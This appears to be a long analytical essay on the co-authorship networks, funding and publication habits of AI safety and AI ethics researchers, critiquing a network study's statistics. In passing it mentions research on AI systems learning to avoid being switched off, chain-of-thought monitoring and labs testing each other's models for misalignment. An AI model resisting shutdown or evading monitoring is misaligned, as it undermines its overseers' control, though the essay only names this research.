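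A better test would shuffle the papers' labels, relabel every author from the shuffled papers, and then calculate homophily. Any excess homophily in the real network would have to come from people's choice of subjects and colleagues. One could also look at whole papers instead of pairs, and measure how each paper's authors are divided when they are labelled only by their other papers. Veldt, Benson and Kleinberg, writing in *Science Advances* (2023), point out that homophily has traditionally been measured on graphs although many social interactions happen in groups, and co-authorship is a good example.

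### Evidence without the circularity

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers are tied if they share an author. A paper's label comes from its words and its ties come from its author list, so the labels don't produce the ties. If each paper's label were decided by a coin toss, two papers by the same person would have the same label half the time. In the real network, homophily is 71.2 per cent.

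The figures for the two groups (46.5 per cent for safety papers and 61.6 per cent for ethics papers) imply that random pairing would give 52 per cent, and that assortativity is about 0.40. This is better evidence of separation than anything in the author network, but it shows a much weaker separation. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference between the networks to a few bridging authors who make the literature look more integrated than the people are, but a simpler explanation is that the author network exaggerates the separation.

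The paper network has its own bias towards prolific people, since someone with twenty papers creates 190 ties and someone with two creates one. The rest of the 71.2 per cent could come from specialisation, because most researchers return to subjects they know. A comparison of machine translation with speech recognition, for example, would probably show the same pattern. Without such a comparison, it is impossible to tell whether safety and ethics are further apart than any other two subjects.

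If everyone had exactly two papers, drawn at random from the corpus, about 41 per cent of authors would be pure. People with more papers would be pure less often, so the chance figure for the real group must be lower. The actual share is 49 per cent, so researchers stick to one side more than chance would predict, but about half of those with several papers have used the vocabulary of both.

### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

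Roytburg and Miller ranked authors by number of co-authors. The top 1 per cent, about 46 people, are on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5 per cent, about 228 people, are on 88.1 per cent.

Shortest paths also ran through a few people among Newman's physicists, so these numbers are less unusual than they sound. A six-step path has five people between its ends. If each had a 35 per cent chance of being in the top group, 88 per cent of such paths would include at least one member of it.

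Nearly all of the concentration would remain if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. With shuffled labels, the top 5 per cent are on 86.4 per cent of the paths between the groups, and the real figure is 1.7 points higher. For the top 1 per cent, the real figure is 58.0 per cent, compared with 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

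The gap is larger, at 11 points, when compared with rewired ties, which put 77.0 per cent of the paths through the top 5 per cent. But almost any real network looks more dependent on a few connectors than its rewired version, and that alone could explain the difference.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the table behind this claim is about authors. The error appears in both the preprint and the proceedings. It matters because 5 per cent of the papers would be 322 works that cross between the fields, whereas 5 per cent of the authors are 228 people with many co-authors, who may never have written about both subjects in one paper.

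### Removing the best-connected authors

To test how fragile the links are, Roytburg and Miller deleted the authors with the most co-authors, up to 200 of them, and recalculated the shares of paths:

| Authors removed | Top 5%: real | Top 5%: shuffled labels | Top 5%: rewired ties | Top 1%: real | Top 1%: shuffled labels | Top 1%: rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
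| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They conclude that the exchange between the fields depends critically on a few individuals, because the share of the top 1 per cent falls to zero after 100 removals. But the top 1 per cent are only about 46 people. Once they have all been deleted, no path can run through them. The share is also zero in both randomised networks, for the same reason. (Some of the 46 seem to have survived the first 50 deletions, perhaps because the two rankings differ slightly.)

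The table gives the share of the remaining shortest paths that run through the original leaders, so a falling share means that a larger proportion of those paths go through other researchers. After 200 deletions, about half of the remaining shortest paths avoid the top 5 per cent entirely. *Closing the Gap*, a newsletter piece by bradleclerc, took the zero to mean that safety and ethics become completely disconnected when the top 1 per cent of bridging authors leave, but the table doesn't show how many pairs of researchers are still connected.

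The share of the top 5 per cent falls by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired ties, although Roytburg and Miller write that the decline far outpaces that in the randomised networks. Only the share of the top 1 per cent falls further in the real network, by a few points more over the first 50 deletions. It is then slightly, but not significantly, lower than with shuffled labels.

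Deleting authors also raises homophily:

| Authors removed | Homophily | Implied assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 85.8% | 0.72 |
| 200 | 89.7% | 0.79 |
| 300 | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 400 | 90.7% | 0.81 |

The labels could also produce this result, although it looks like better evidence that a few people connect the fields. Authors with many co-authors usually have many papers, and authors with many papers are usually mixed. Deleting the best-connected authors therefore leaves a larger share of pure authors, among whom homophily is 100 per cent by definition. A fair comparison would delete the same number of mixed authors with few co-authors. If homophily rose just as much, the best-connected people would have no special role.

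In the paper network, the corresponding deletions of the best-connected papers raise homophily only from 71.2 to 74.7 per cent. Homophily rises from 46.5 to 62.0 per cent for safety papers but falls from 61.6 to 56.7 per cent for ethics papers. Any contact that the best-connected papers create between the fields seems to be mostly on the safety side.

In the preprint's abstract, Roytburg and Miller claimed that removing a few brokers sharply increases segregation. They cut the claim from the abstract of the proceedings version but kept the argument in the text.

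### How far apart are they?

Distances give a milder picture. The preprint lists the share of pairs of authors who can reach each other within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Within safety | Within ethics | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. This is because ethics is the more scattered field, and its members are not specifically cut off from safety. The likelihood of reaching a researcher in the other group is 44 per cent below the average of the two within-group likelihoods at three steps, 12 per cent below at five and 3 per cent below at seven, where the gap is no longer statistically significant. Circular labels would produce much the same pattern, since they make close neighbours resemble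 each other and have less effect at greater distances.

The proceedings version gives only the 16.9 per cent figure, which Roytburg and Miller compare with the 21.5 per cent they would expect if labels were random. That comparison overstates the separation, because random labels should give the average over all pairs in the network. With 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, the percentages in the table average 18.6. An average of 21.5 would require about 83 per cent of authors to be in safety.

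The most likely explanation is that this test treated mixed authors as a separate group and shuffled their labels along with everyone else's. Mixed authors have more papers and therefore more co-authors, so giving some of them a safety or ethics label shortens the expected distances. If so, 2.9 points of the 4.6-point shortfall arise because pure authors are poorly connected to everyone, and only 1.7 points come from the division between safety and ethics.

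Roytburg and Miller find a similar shift towards longer paths when they account for how often people write together. But their description of the weights is confusing. Taken literally, it inverts the number of shared papers twice, which would put frequent co-authors further apart than people who have written only one paper together.

### What other studies from 2026 add

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have repeated the network analysis. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* describes a project to map co-authorship and institutions in AI ethics. The project could at least show how scattered that field is on its own. The other recent studies look at texts or ask researchers about their work.

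Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score the full text of each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged and the other 163 as polite coexistence (72), attempts to build bridges (59) or confrontation (32).

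This is useful support for the view that the two literatures rarely engage with each other, because the corpus and the method are both different. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the disagreement, and their scores don't measure refusal. A paper on a better way to detect adversarial images gets the lowest score because it never mentions ethics. They also found that the two fields share several problems, including explaining what models do, building trustworthy benchmarks and governing AI. The wording of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers over time, although they caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

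The two groups also do very different work. In Silva's data, 78 per cent of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11 per cent of safety abstracts. About a tenth of ethics papers study people directly, compared with 1 per cent of safety papers. A researcher who interviews benefit claimants has little reason to write a paper with one who traces circuits inside a model, even if they get on well.

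*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found that those with a technical background worked across disciplines less often than the others. Most respondents were recruited through the IASEAI conference, so they were probably more interested in the other field than the average researcher is. The survey also compares disciplines rather than safety and ethics, and a technical researcher may well work on fairness.

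bradleclerc suggests money as the cause. A single donor, Open Philanthropy, provided about 60 per cent of outside funding for AI safety in 2024, while universities, governments and progressive foundations pay for most ethics research. A proposal to use interpretability to study racial bias would fit neither set of funders. That may be true of grant-funded institutes, but it can't explain much of what happens at conferences, where only about a twentieth of the safety papers in the 2026 count acknowledge Open Philanthropy. Work of this kind also exists. Silva found a 2024 NeurIPS paper that applied an interpretability method for image generators to bias.

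bradleclerc also compares the 83.1 per cent with a study of Brazilian science, in which 64.8 per cent of collaborations stayed within a discipline, while conceding that the two can't be matched directly. The comparison is even weaker than that, because a field with more groups has far fewer within-group ties by chance. If Brazilian science consisted of ten disciplines of equal size, 64.8 per cent would correspond to an assortativity of 0.61, nearly the same as the 0.66 for safety and ethics.

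### Proposals for closing the gap

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their results cover only conference papers since 2020 and authors with at least two such papers, and that other definitions of safety and ethics could change the numbers. They propose that researchers build shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats social groups fairly. They also propose that researchers combine their methods, using interpretability to audit systems for bias and participatory design methods to decide which human values an AI system should follow. They also want conferences to hold joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both groups.

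The first two proposals make sense however deep the division is, since they depend on problems the fields share. The case for new venues is weaker. In Silva's data, 66 per cent of ethics papers and 97 per cent of safety papers appear at general machine-learning and language conferences. Most of these researchers therefore already publish in the same places, although Roytburg and Miller blame the divide partly on separate conferences. A track that requires joint authorship would go further than a shared venue, but it would need people who have a reason to keep writing together after the deadline.

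## How the network changed as frontier companies entered

No published study maps the AI safety co-authorship network at separate points in time. Roytburg and Miller pool the years 2020 to 2025, and the Columbia students pool 2015 to 2025, so a tie from the first year looks the same as a tie from the last. Splitting the students' 200 papers by year would hardly help, because it would leave an average of about 18 per year.

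*A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (2023) maps collaborations between institutions by year in a neighbouring field, language model research. Some early institutions lost their central place. In later years the centre stayed much the same while new organisations joined at the edge. Of the 20 best-connected organisations, 14 were universities and 4 were technology companies.

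The evidence for how the AI safety network changed is scattered across old bibliographies, bylines and yearly counts. It suggests that companies were involved almost from the start of the modern technical field, and that most of the recent growth came from elsewhere.

### Forum posts and early papers

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) analysed 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints. Output rose from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 a year by 2022, partly because the forum opened only in 2018. Most researchers had written fewer than five items, but six had written more than 60: Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Sergey Levine.

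A program then grouped the items into five clusters by the wording of their titles and abstracts, and Kirchner and colleagues listed the five most prolific authors in each. Adding up those authors' items shows how much each cluster depended on them:

| Cluster | Items | By the five most prolific authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (theory) | 988 | 444 | 45% |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | 163 | 29% |
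| Value alignment (working out human preferences) | 670 | 165 | 25% |
| AI governance | 383 | 70 | 18% |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | 75 | 13% |

(The shares are upper limits, because an item by two of the five counts twice.)

Dependence on a few people was highest in the oldest cluster, alignment foundations, and lowest in the cluster on language models, which frontier companies build. As attention moved to language models, output would therefore have become less concentrated in a few people even if no company had hired anyone.

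A co-authorship network would miss much of this early activity. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, and a post with one author produces no ties. Armstrong has 239 items across four of the clusters but could still have had very few co-authors, while some preprints had more than 60. Until 2019, only some forum users could add a co-author to a post. The network therefore became denser as researchers moved from posts to papers, whether or not they collaborated more. The companies expanded in roughly the same years, so a denser network is poor evidence of what they did.

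The other early source, Riedel and Deibel's 2020 *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for transformative AI), lists papers by organisation. They tried to collect everything in a traditional format that 17 safety-focused organisations had produced since 2016, and found about 360 items. Only two of the organisations, DeepMind and OpenAI, are frontier companies today. Most of the others were nonprofits and university centres. But the two companies were already among the four largest contributors to technical safety research, along with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

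Riedel and Deibel also charted which organisations worked together, so their database is the closest thing to an early snapshot of the institutional network. However, it combines five years of data, and they decided against tracking each organisation's output over time because the 2020 figures looked odd. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while those from all organisations fell less, from 92 to 82. The number with no link to the 17 therefore rose from 19 to 32, or from 21 to 39 per cent of the total.

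That could be an early sign of growth outside the established organisations, but the evidence is weak because Riedel and Deibel covered outsiders much less thoroughly. They had no convincing explanation for the drop. Possible causes included the pandemic and a move to blog posts. They may also have missed recent papers, since organisations often learn late what their own researchers have published. One of the nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had by then made its research private by default, so companies were not the only organisations withholding results.

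### The first ties between companies

The best-known early papers have authors from several organisations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) has three authors from Google Brain and one each from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 15 ties between these six authors, eight join someone at Google Brain or OpenAI to someone at a university, three join Google Brain to OpenAI, three are inside Google Brain, and one joins Stanford to Berkeley. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford introduced the idea of safe interruptibility in 2016. The idea concerns how to train a system so that it does not learn to avoid being switched off.

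A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play games and control simulated robots by having people choose the better of two short clips of the programs' behaviour. The paper has two authors from OpenAI, three from DeepMind and one, Tom Brown, with no affiliation. Six of its 15 ties join OpenAI to DeepMind, and none involves a university. Another five involve Brown, so an analyst who drops authors without an affiliation loses a third of the ties.

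By 2017, companies were writing safety papers with universities and with each other. Two bylines can't show how common this was, especially since these papers are famous partly because of who wrote them. The bylines do show how much a snapshot of the network on a given date would depend on small decisions about labels.

OpenAI, for instance, was a nonprofit until it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Labelling organisations by their status at the time would make the 2017 paper a tie between a company and a nonprofit, while using today's status would make it a tie between two companies. The results also depend on which organisations are listed. Riedel and Deibel split the credit for a paper equally among those of their 17 organisations that employed an author or funded the work. Google Brain and Stanford are not on the list, so OpenAI would get all the credit for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,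 on which it had one of the six authors, unless another of the 17 funded the paper.

Researchers also keep their co-authors when they change employers. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano are on both papers. In 2016 Amodei was at Google Brain and Christiano at Berkeley, so their tie joined a company to a university. By 2017 both were at OpenAI, so their tie was within one organisation. This change would have raised yearly homophily, even though the same two people were still working together.

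### New companies and old colleagues

Anthropic's founding had the opposite effect on labels. A group of OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Brown, left and founded the company in 2021.

Suppose four colleagues at OpenAI write a paper together in 2020. The paper creates six ties, all inside the company, so it adds none to the institutional network. Two of the four then leave for Anthropic, and in 2021 all four publish a second paper, begun before the split. Four of the same six ties now run between companies, and the share of ties inside one organisation falls from 100 to 33 per cent. The institutional network gains a tie between OpenAI and Anthropic, with a strength of ln 5, or 1.61, under the Columbia students' formula. This tie comes from a team finishing its work after splitting up, but in the network it looks like two rivals starting to cooperate.

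A pooled network can mislabel ties even without a second paper. If the analyst uses each author's latest affiliation for the whole period, a 2017 paper would create a tie between Amodei and Brown inside Anthropic, four years before Anthropic existed. Google's 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind causes another problem, since ties that used to run between two research groups now lie inside one.

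The founding could also have removed ties. If the people who left stopped writing with their former colleagues, a network for 2022 would lack ties that a network for 2020 had. Nobody has counted which happened more often. Researchers could avoid mistaking old collaborations for new ones by counting a tie between two companies as new only if the two authors had never published together while they had the same employer.

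Some recent papers would pass that test. In July 2025, 41 researchers signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on checking the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and people from nonprofits, universities and the British government. One was Shane Legg of DeepMind, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper. Many of the signatories had never shared an employer, so the collaboration did not come only from old teams.

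But a position paper is closer to a joint statement than to a joint experiment. This one has 41 authors and adds 820 ties to the network, 55 times as many as the 2017 paper, which reported months of shared technical work. Newman's weighting reduces its total to 20.5, against 3 for the 2017 paper. That is still high for a document that many of its authors may only have commented on. In an unweighted network for 2025, this paper alone could account for a large part of all ties between frontier companies.

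Companies can also cooperate without creating a co-authorship tie. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misaligned behaviour, which requires a good deal of trust between competitors. They published their findings separately, so this work doesn't appear in a co-authorship network. These examples show that frontier companies still work together on safety, but not whether that has become more common since 2017.

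### Growth outside the organised field

Proper counts exist for the years since 2019. Silva found that safety research rose from 0.5 per cent of the papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The conferences almost tripled in size over that time, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to nearly 1,300. More than half of the safety papers from those six years appeared in 2025, so any network that pools the period mainly reflects the end of it.

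In the 2026 conference count, the share of safety papers with a tie to a safety organisation, fellowship or funder on the project's list fell from 56 per cent in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16 per cent in 2026 (150 of 954).

With only nine papers in the sample, the true share in 2019 could be anywhere from about 20 to 85 per cent. The project's totals provide a better baseline. About 600 papers had a tie over the whole period, 150 of them from 2026. That leaves roughly 450 of the 1,330 or so earlier papers with full texts, or a third. The share therefore fell from about one in three before 2026 to fewer than one in six in 2026. The project calls this decline slight, which doesn't fit its figures. The decline is too large for chance, but it may be partly due to the data, for instance if the texts for 2026 were less complete.

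The organised field grew thirtyfold, from 5 papers in 2019 to 150 in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 is not included. Papers from outside it increased from 4 to 804, or about two hundredfold.

The count doesn't show who these other authors are. Many must be university researchers who took up language-model safety as the models became important. Some could work at companies not thought of as safety organisations. The series measures the share of an organised community that includes frontier companies, nonprofits, fellowships and university institutes, so that share could fall while the companies' own share rose.

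Newcomers on this scale are a problem for existing network analyses. Roytburg and Miller excluded everyone with only one paper, which removes most recent arrivals. Applying the same rule to each year separately would remove even more of them, because few researchers publish two safety papers at these conferences in one year. The network would then show a stable core even though the field's membership was changing rapidly.

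### Are companies publishing less?

A falling share could also mean that companies keep more of their research to themselves. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a broad decline in public research on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report by Heikkilä and Morris that DeepMind may be withholding research for competitive reasons. They also mention that DeepMind's researchers may have less time for papers, because the lab used to do only research and is now responsible for Gemini, Google's main AI product.

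The decline is hard to take at face value, because Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also had notable drops. Three leading universities are very unlikely to have written fewer papers on generative AI in 2024, during a boom. In the AI preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal collected, the numbers of purely academic papers and of papers with company authors each grew by more than 40 per cent that year. Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex in early 2025, and the most likely reason for the widespread drop is that the database was still missing papers from 2024. Only the extra decline at DeepMind needs another explanation. It could reflect deliberate restraint or the 2023 merger, which changed the affiliation that authors write on their papers and may have made the papers harder to match.

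Declines in the most recent data are common in this literature. Kirchner and colleagues first found a sharp fall in alignment preprints after 2019, because the reading lists they started from ended in 2020. When they trained a classifier to find newer preprints, the data instead showed an increase as fast as the one on the forum. Riedel and Deibel's unexplained drop also came in the last year of their data. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, only 12 of more than 3,000 papers from December 2025 had both academic and company authors, compared with the usual 15 to 25 per cent, and they rightly treated that month as incomplete. Any claim that companies have recently stopped publishing needs to be checked against a later edition of the same data.

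Strauss and colleagues' figures on declining publication also cover all of generative AI. Within safety and reliability, the researchers describe a notable acceleration in the companies' work on alignment and testing. If frontier companies have become more secretive, they may be mostly withholding research on how to make models more capable, which would help competitors most.

Some safety research probably still stays inside the companies. Publishing it could help competitors, and Delaney and colleagues also mention that writing a proper paper takes effort, so a team may decide not to bother. A company can use an unpublished result to improve its own model, whereas a doctoral student gets little credit for a result until it is published.

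That difference in incentives would affect the network as well as the number of papers. Academics need publications for their careers, so a project with a university partner is probably more likely to be published than a purely internal one. If so, limits on publication make companies look less insular than they are, because most of the unpublished papers have no outside authors.

### Industry's share of AI research as a whole

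Research on AI in general is a useful comparison, because a change that happened everywhere needs no explanation specific to safety. Several studies find that industry's part in conference research peaked a few years ago:

- *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) looked at experimental papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with an industry author rose over the decade as a whole but has fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021.
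- *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of joint papers was flat from 2010 to 2017 and then rose until 2020 or 2021.
- *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* puts the share of industry-funded conference papers at 0.6 per cent in 1998, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022, and warns that less funding need not mean less presence.

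Between 2020 and 2024, industry collaboration rose rapidly in computer vision but fell in machine learning. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* suggests that the drop came from companies building their own research teams and needing universities less.

The latest figures come from Maganur and Kejriwal, who cover preprints up to 2025. The first column of figures below includes their correction for missing affiliations, and the other two use only papers with known affiliations:

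| Year | Papers with a company author | Authors per company-only paper | Authors per academic-only paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 36% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 2022 | 35% | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 32% | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 2024 | 35% | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 36% | 7.7 | 4.8 |

The companies' share is the same at the end as at the beginning. The dip in 2023 is small enough that the correction, which relies on 50 hand-checked papers a year, could have caused it. Without the correction, the share would have fallen from 38 to 35 per cent, so whether it fell or ended unchanged depends on how one handles missing affiliations. The companies' collaboration index also shows no lasting rise.

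However, company papers now have many more authors. If every company-only paper had the average number of authors, each would have produced about 8 ties in 2021 and 26 in 2025. An academic paper would have produced about 5 and 9. In an unweighted network, the companies' share of ties would have risen sharply with no change in their share of papers. Researchers comparing raw networks from 2021 and 2025 could easily mistake this for companies taking over the field.

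"Industry" in these studies also includes far more than the frontier companies. In *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Microsoft Research Asia has the most joint papers, with 612, followed by Alibaba with 544, while Google has 57. The general figures are good evidence that industry's overall share has not risen rapidly since 2021, but weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, whose papers are a tiny fraction of the total.

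### Three explanations for a shift

If the companies' share of safety papers changed, there are three possible reasons: the companies did more or less research, outsiders did, or the companies published a different part of what they did. Let W be the amount of safety research at companies, measured in potential papers, p the fraction they publish, and O the number of papers from everyone else. Then

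company papers / other papers = W × p / O

Company papers and other papers can be counted from bylines. But the number of company papers is the amount of research companies do multiplied by the share they publish, and bylines can't separate the two. A company that doubled its research and halved the share it published would have the same number of papers as before.

The conference count has 804 papers from 2026 without a tie to the organised field and 150 with one. The organised field would have needed about 402 papers to keep its earlier share of a third. Secrecy could explain the whole decline in share only if these organisations had held back the other 252, more than 60 per cent of their output. That isn't credible, since the list includes fellowships and university institutes that want their people to publish. Growth among outsiders must be the main reason for the decline. The organised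 field also did more research, since its published papers increased so much. How much more the companies did, and how much of it they held back, is unknown.

### A yearly comparison that could tell them apart

The conference papers would be the best starting point, because the same rule selected them every year and the list is public. The early years each have too few papers for a separate network, but 2019 to 2023 together have 215, which could be compared with 370 from 2024, 744 from 2025 and 999 from 2026.

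The analyst would record each author's affiliation as printed on the paper, and mark mergers, new companies and pairs of former colleagues. Preprints and reports on company websites should form a separate corpus. Company authors who disappear from conferences but appear in that corpus have changed where they publish, while secrecy is a more likely explanation if they disappear from both.

Larger networks usually have larger giant components and more people at their centre, so comparing 215 papers with 999 would be misleading. The remedy is to draw 215 papers at random from each later period, build a network from them, and average the results over a thousand draws. Each network would also need its own null model, preferably one that preserves the growing size of company teams by moving authors between papers, as Chodrow's did.

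The three explanations would then lead to different results, if only one of them were true at a time:

| | Companies did more | Outsiders did more | Companies published less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company papers | rise | stay the same | fall |
| Other papers | stay the same | rise | stay the same |
| Companies' share of papers | rises | falls | falls |
| Papers per safety researcher at companies | stay the same, if the extra work comes from new staff | stay the same | fall |

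The last row requires knowing how many people do safety research at each company, which bylines don't show. Staff lists and career profiles could provide a rough number. Tracking the people who were already publishing from companies in the first period would also help. If they still work there as safety researchers but no longer appear on papers, the company is probably publishing less of their work. If they have moved to management or product teams, the company may be doing less research.

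An analyst should wait a year before measuring the most recent period, or collect every period's papers after the same delay. The analyst would also need a version of the networks without position papers, since a single statement with 41 signatures could outweigh a year of ordinary collaboration between companies.

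## What interviews and career records add

Two researchers can work closely for years without writing a paper together, and a co-authorship network won't show their connection. One may mentor the other or approve their grant, or the two may share an office or criticise each other's drafts on a forum.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from late 2025, describes several ties around METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. It has also hired people from organisations linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving and is Transformer's main funder. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards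 and Innovation when the article came out, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. His career and marriage thus connect a company, two nonprofits, a government body and a funder, but his bylines show only some of these connections.

Some of these ties leave other records:

| Tie | Where an analyst might find it |
|---|---|
| Mentoring | acknowledgments, fellowship websites |
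| Funding | acknowledgments, lists of grants |
| Former employment | career profiles, affiliations on older papers |
| Forum discussion | public comments |
| Friendship | interviews, if at all |

Missing ties can change which people look important. In the six-author example, suppose A and E met on a fellowship and still comment on each other's drafts. Adding that tie lowers the betweenness of C and D from six to two, the same as A and E, so C and D no longer stand out. By leaving out such ties, co-authorship networks may exaggerate how much a field depends on a few connectors.

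### How people join and who pays

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of these ties in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their study is qualitative and covers four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

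Ahmed and colleagues describe a recruitment path that starts at university. A hypothetical computer science student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while still reading safety research on the forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues say this path is close to a real one, and a funder's 2023 survey of 329 people supports them. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 25 per cent of respondents listed a university group among their four main influences, 20 per cent listed the careers service 80,000 Hours, and 12 per cent listed effective altruism conferences. Sixty per cent named something the funder's team had paid for, so the funder was partly measuring its own success.

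Money also brings in people who don't share the community's views. Ahmed began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his company went bankrupt. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching, and that they regarded this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. A funding tie is therefore poor evidence that somebody belongs to the community. She also described forum users advising each other to play down their connection with effective altruism. If researchers follow that advice, counts of funders in acknowledgments will be too low.

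Ahmed and colleagues find members of the community spread across companies, universities and policy organisations. This fits the network studies, including the Columbia students' finding that authors with several affiliations connect the field. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately didn't examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in any depth. Climate scientists also have student groups, favourite funders and prizes, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually close-knit. It appeared in a special issue that was openly critical of the AI industry and whose contributors reviewed each other's papers, so it had less outside scrutiny than one might want.

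### Why some researchers avoid academic venues

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer's account of his 2023 post, the three usual answers were that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

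Others told Transformer that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may see writing papers as a distraction. Peer review in computer science is also often bad because overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots. Much of machine learning relies on preprints for the same reasons.

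Close ties also save time in hiring. Alex Altair, who recently recruited a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. That seems reasonable for a team of five, but if everyone hires this way, a capable researcher who doesn't know the right people has little chance. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology found entering AI safety the most complicated career move they had made.

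The need for speed justifies posting results early but not keeping them away from outsiders, since a researcher can post a preprint today and submit it to a conference next month. Krueger's first answer is more worrying, because it rests on the assumption that nobody outside the circle has anything useful to add. Researchers in language processing, by contrast, complained that newcomers from the safety community working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a model do, ignored mainstream venues and kept reinventing existing methods.

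There is a little evidence on whether outsiders check the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way. He doesn't give a figure for other kinds of AI research, where independent replication may be just as rare.

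Transformer also has evidence on secrecy, which bylines can't provide. It reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what staff could publish from around 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people took on. That suggests publication limits reduce the amount of research as well as the share that gets published. This is one anonymous account of one company, so it can't show how large the effect is.

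The article describes a field concentrated in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but in the conference count, most safety papers come from outside the organised field. Both can be right because they describe different people. The insularity debate is about the organised community, which has a large influence on companies and governments but produces perhaps a sixth of recent conference papers on safety. Transformer's statement that companies and nonprofits increasingly do the safety work instead of universities may hold for research on the newest models, but it doesn't fit the conference papers as a whole.

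### Did a small group write the scheming papers?

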